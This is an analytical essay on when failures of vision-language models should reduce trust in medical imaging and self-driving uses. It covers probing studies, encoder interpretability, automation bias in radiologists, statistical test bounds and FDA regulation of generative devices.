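A model can contain the right information and still give the wrong answer, as the probes of CLIP showed for colours and shapes. Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. The right repair depends on whether the information is missing or unused. If a model calls a red traffic light "green", the encoder may have lost the colour, and then a better encoder would help. If the encoder's output still contains the colour, the fault lies in how the language model finds and uses it.

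In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. For every wrong answer, they used a probe to check whether the image vectors contained evidence of the object and of its correct attribute. They found evidence of both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

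A probe can be wrong, so they also calculated a lower limit by adding noise to the object. The probe found no evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors with the original images and, as their figures imply, in about 69% with the noise. They assume that it would miss evidence at least this often if the evidence really were absent. In that case, evidence is absent in at most

$$\frac{15.6\%}{69\%}\approx 22.5\%$$

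of the errors and present in at least 77.5%. The lower limit for Qwen is 61.0%. The assumption could fail if the probe guesses from the object itself. Grass is usually green, so a vector that contains only "grass" may look like evidence of "green".

Veikherman and colleagues also tested their account by increasing the model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their account, but about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained.

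*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) used probes to study image changes that don't affect a model's answer. In six VLMs, a probe on the image encoder distinguished changed from unchanged images with 72% to 79% accuracy, although the answers rarely changed. The paper subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. This exaggerates the difference, because random guessing would already be right half the time. Detecting an altered image is also easier than finding the detail needed to answer a question.

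*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites research showing that probes can overstate visual grounding unless the experimenter also tests them without the image. If a probe still detects "yellow" after a picture of a banana is removed, it is detecting the language prior. Analysis of a model's internals therefore needs the same controls as tests of its answers.

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model lacks an ability or fails to use it without examining the model's internals. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images, such as the sum of two values in a chart. They then tested whether the model could read the two values from the chart and whether it could add them when given them as text. In 17.7% to 75.6% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the type of image, the model could do both but still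 gave the wrong sum or comparison.

Wang and colleagues then trained models to write down the values before answering, which repaired 92.5% to 98.1% of these failures. A person can check the written values against the chart, but a free-form rationale about a chest radiograph is harder to check and to score exactly.

### Whether stronger models are easier to understand

Internal analysis helps a doctor or a safety engineer only if people can understand what it finds. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared how understandable such findings are for six image encoders. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were the foundation models CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The study used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks each internal vector into a few *features* from a large set. A feature might respond to traffic lights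 or to a turtle's shell.

Participants saw images that a feature responded to strongly, with heat maps showing where it responded. They then either clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to respond, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, 50 is the chance level for clicks. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

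| | Clicks | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled photographs) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labelled photographs, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models were harder to understand than ViT-B, which is similar in size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although they did worst on it in both respects shown here. Features that respond to a small, well-defined part of an image were easier to understand than those that respond to large areas.

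Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's performance on other tasks is unrelated to how understandable it is. Six models are too few to establish this, since by their calculation a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations between understandability and performance at recognizing objects and dividing images into regions were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so stronger models may be harder to understand. The results do contradict the hope that models automatically become easier to understand as they get better.

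The study covers only encoders, not the language models that turn their output into answers. A person who perfectly understood the features for "horse" and "grass" would still not know whether the model represents the horse as eating the grass or the reverse.

### Audit or false reassurance

Supporters argue that explanations let people audit a system. A doctor can reject a report that describes the wrong lung, and an engineer can compare a car's stated reason with its path. Song and colleagues could not have discovered that their model gave a reason for one turn but planned another if it had not written the reason down.

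Critics reply that a convincing explanation makes people trust an answer more than they should. This is plausible, but the studies discussed here do not establish it. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the heat maps they tested "reassuring but not faithful", and the results for DINOv2 show that people can feel sure about a feature they have misunderstood. But none of the studies measured whether doctors accept more wrong diagnoses when they see a heat map, or whether drivers take longer to intervene after reading an explanation.

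Both positions are compatible if people use explanations only to find faults. A false statement in an explanation is a good reason to check the answer, but a true statement is weak evidence that the answer is right. If a hospital or carmaker offers an explanation as proof of safety, someone needs to test it by changing the image or the stated reason.

Testing a model by changing its input images requires no access to its internal values. Swapping a radiograph for another patient's would have revealed LLaVA-RAD's failure, whatever its heat map looked like. Similarly, a pair of images in which the subjects swap roles would reveal a model that confuses those roles.

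But a changed answer does not show which part of the image the model used, although covering one part at a time can narrow this down. When an answer wrongly stays the same, researchers usually need access to the model's internal values to find the step that failed, and the makers of closed commercial models do not normally give hospitals that access.

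## When a failure on a test justifies distrust in use

Hospitals and carmakers have to decide whether to rely on a model before anyone has found all its faults. The argument for distrust has five steps:

1. Safe use requires knowing where a system makes mistakes, so that someone can check it there.
2. People estimate this from what a person would find difficult. They expect anyone who can diagnose a rare disease to know left from right.
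3. VLMs break this rule, because they can fail at the easy task and succeed at the hard one.
4. Average accuracy doesn't reveal such failures, because the cases that cause them may be rare or the wording may give the answer away.
5. Trust that rests on a person's sense of difficulty or on average accuracy is therefore unfounded.

Knowing where a model makes mistakes can matter more than knowing how many it makes. Suppose two models are each 98% accurate on 1,000 chest radiographs. Model A misreads all 20 that show a pacemaker, while model B's 20 mistakes are scattered at random. A hospital that knows about model A's weakness can have a radiologist read the radiographs with pacemakers instead of the model, but no such rule would help with model B. If the hospital doesn't know about it, every patient with a pacemaker gets a wrong result.

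The argument removes two common reasons for trusting VLMs, but it does not show that they are unsafe. A hospital may have better reasons to trust a model, such as good results in a test on its own scans. A failure also counts only against uses that need the missing ability. A model that confuses left and right may still be good at telling whether a mole looks suspicious.

Even a question no doctor would ask, such as whether the grass is eating the horse, can show that a model lacks an ability everyone assumed it had. The third step requires nothing more. Some people dismiss the tests as contrived, but that objection is weaker for swapped radiographs and missing images, since hospitals do lose files or mix them up.

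### How people predict a model's mistakes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested the second step with text-only models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

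People revised their estimates in regular ways, and a small language model learned to predict when they would. It predicts that people change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour makes people doubt that the model that gave it can handle chemistry, while a right answer hardly raises their expectations.

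People judge each other's abilities by how well they do on other tasks, but this reasoning can mislead them about models. They may wrongly assume that a model can tell left from right because it diagnosed a rare disease, or that it can't diagnose anything because it confused left and right.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's performance in use depends on which questions people choose to give it:

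$$\text{performance in use}=\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here *h* is the share of question *x* among all the questions people give to model *f*, and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus might give it only 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus might give it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets 200 of the 300 right. The second model is more capable, but it gives its user more wrong answers.

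The researchers then scored how well the answers of eight models matched people's expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a wrong answer was no worse than a missed opportunity to use the model, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When mistakes were so harmful that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, behind much weaker models such as Alpaca, at 0.392.

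The difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is too small to prove that stronger models are more misleading, especially since it comes from only 500 pairs of questions. Under the 99% rule, the score is close to the average chance of a mistake that people would expect on questions the model then gets wrong. This was 38% or 39% for all eight models, so people would have given the models a better than 60% chance of correctly answering the questions they failed. That supports the second and third steps more strongly than GPT-4's last place does. But the figures rely on predictions of what people would expect, rather than on expectations people stated about these models. The pairs were also random, so the first question often had little to do with the second.

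No comparable survey seems to exist for questions about images, but a program might be able to do some of the predicting instead. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier VLMs fail in a small number of recurring ways, and that a small model can learn to predict from the input alone whether and how a VLM will fail. A hospital could use such a predictor to send risky cases straight to a radiologist, but would first have to show that it works on the hospital's own scans.

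The same paper gives a reason not to use a second VLM as the check. When at least one model in a pair got a question wrong, both did 32% to 37% of the time. If both models make equally many mistakes, the second gets about half of the questions that the first got wrong wrong too. When two models failed on the same question, the reason was the same in up to 71% to 76% of cases, according to labels from GPT-5.

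### Whether a doctor or driver would catch the mistake

Most proposed systems keep a person in charge who could correct the model. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, makes that correction less reliable.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

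| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions combines the help from correct ones with the harm from wrong ones. The product was also fictitious, and its 30% error rate in the second part of the study may differ greatly from a real product's.

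The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography. Participants first gave their own diagnosis, then saw a heat map and the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Giving their own answer first may have protected them, but the tasks and participants differed too much to be sure. When software drafts a report, the radiologist usually starts from the model's text instead.

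These figures also support a common reply to the argument for distrust, which is that people make mistakes too. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the AI's feedback would raise average accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than 74% of cases. A hospital could reasonably use a model that helps most patients, even if it sometimes misleads a doctor. But if the model fails on a particular kind of patient, those patients may get worse care than they would have without it, even if average accuracy rises. The same failure can also affect every hospital that installs the model, whereas a radiologist's blind spot affects only one practice.

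Warning doctors that an AI system is unreliable is not enough to stop them from relying on it. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice on chest radiographs even when the experimenters had warned them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, not that it had pointed out something they had missed.

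Doctors catch many errors. *Black Box Warning* mentions a study of electrocardiograms in which a program had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of the cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. Still, the error led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. People can also reject good advice, as five radiology societies point out in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. They add that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI reliably correct each other.

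None of these experiments used the strange errors that VLMs make. Fluid reported around the wrong lung might be easier to catch than a wrong BI-RADS rating, because anyone who looks at the radiograph can see which side the fluid is on. But a doctor in a hurry will check what seems difficult, and may skip the side because it seems easy. Researchers could test this by putting left-right errors into drafted reports and counting how many radiologists sign them without correcting the error.

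A driver has less time than a doctor to notice a mistake, and attention can lapse. *Black Box Warning* notes that autopilots did not eliminate aircraft crashes, partly because people became complacent. The same can happen in cars. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

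A single crash does not show how often safety drivers fail. The safety driver in DrivingBench intervened in every failed attempt, but the car was slow and everyone expected it to go wrong. Supervision probably gets harder as a system improves, because a driver who hasn't seen a mistake for months has little reason to keep watching.

### How many clean cases it takes

Testing can replace guesses about a model's reliability, but it takes many cases. If a model's error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance is only 5%:

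$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A developer who wants to claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 needs 3,000 cases without an error. If one error occurs, the developer needs about 4,700 cases for the same claim.

The bound applies only to cases drawn from the same mix as the test, so a result from one hospital may not hold at another with different patients or scanners. The bound also applies to the mix as a whole, not to each kind of patient in it. The table shows the probability that a randomly drawn test includes no patients with mirrored organs, a condition that occurs in about one in 10,000 people.

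| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of no patient with mirrored organs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

A model that fails on every patient with mirrored organs but is otherwise perfect would have a 74% chance of passing the test with 3,000 cases. The claim that it makes fewer than one error in 1,000 cases would be true overall but false for these patients. To support the same claim for them, the developer would need to test 3,000 people with the condition, and finding that many at random would take about 30 million patients. Developers therefore have to look for rare cases deliberately.

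Similar test cases provide less evidence than independent ones. DriveBench has 19,200 camera frames, but they come from only 200 moments of driving. If a model had made no mistakes on them, 3/200, or 1.5%, would be a more defensible upper bound on its error rate than 3/19,200, or 1 in 6,400, which treats every frame as independent.

The same formula shows why a useful crash record takes so long to build. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have a lower death rate, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. The 170 million miles behind Waymo's crash figures would not be enough, even if nobody had died. Those miles are more informative about minor crashes, which happen far more often.

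Newer models have overcome some of the failures, such as confusing the roles of two clearly marked people. This is a good reason to test them again, but the cases an old model handled without error don't count towards the new model's record. A model with a better average can still have a serious weakness, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on rare anatomy. If a new model passes both the ordinary test and the specific tests its predecessors failed, the old results are no longer a reason to distrust it.

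### Generative models in clinics in late 2026

AI is common in radiology, but most of it is not generative. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) describes a study in which radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 authorizations that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by December 2025. Most of these radiology tools do a single task, such as flagging a possible fracture.

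Some of these tools now contain foundation models. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that one such tool, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, marks suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. A detector that receives only an image can't get its answer from the wording of a question, but it can still rely on the wrong part of the image.

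Generative models that draft whole reports are at an earlier stage in the United States. Radiologists at Radiology Partners, a large practice, use Mosaic Clinical Technologies' models under a research protocol. In March 2026, Mosaic's chest X-ray model became the first generative radiology model to receive the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation. Aidoc (2026) announced the same designation for its report-drafting software in June, and Harrison.ai announced its own in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

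South Korea has gone further. Herald Business' *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작”* reports that the company Deepnoid has a licence for M4CXR, a generative model that drafts preliminary findings from a chest radiograph in 2.3 seconds. Deepnoid trained the model on more than 10 million radiographs and reports, and plans to bring it into hospitals through a national network.

Approval of a product does not mean that many doctors use it. South Korea had approved 549 AI devices by mid-2026, but its national health insurance covered only 49 of them, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's medical AI advances, but clinical adoption remains slow* (2026).

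### What regulators ask for

The FDA has no final guidance specifically for generative devices. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is not binding. According to JD Supra's *FDA Issues New Recommendations on Use of AI for Medical Devices*, the draft advises manufacturers to describe a device's inputs and outputs, its intended users and their training, and how much it automates.

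In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years.

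Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the contents in detail. The FDA would ask for more evidence the more independently a device acts and the worse the consequences of a wrong output. The manufacturer would first test the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it, on up to ten kinds of ability. It would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways:

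- testing the device on past patients' data
- running it in a hospital without showing its output to doctors
- trying it on actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- running a study that follows patients from the start

The paper models this approach on how medicine assesses doctors, whose exams also don't cover every possible case. Those exams work partly because related abilities tend to come together, so an examiner can assume that a candidate who recognises a rare tumour also knows left from right. That assumption fails for VLMs, so their tests have to include tasks that would seem too easy for a medical exam.

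Some of the proposed tests would help, such as rewording the question, changing the order of the inputs, and checking for false confidence and automation bias. Innolitics' list does not include removing a radiograph or replacing it with another patient's, but both would fit under robustness.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which advises manufacturers and proposed this to the FDA in 2024, argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. Monitoring can cover more cases than most studies, but someone has to notice the errors, and a doctor who has accepted a wrong report won't complain about it. The FDA therefore suggests that independent clinicians review a sample. If one report in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance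 of containing an error, so reviewers would also need to pick out unusual patients.

Updates need similar care. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. The discussion paper raises a harder case, in which the foundation model's supplier changes the model and the device maker has to detect the change and respond.

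Vehicle rules focus on the whole car. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own new cars as meeting federal safety standards and don't need the pre-sale approval required for many medical devices. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car could meet that standard even if its VLM often misread the road.
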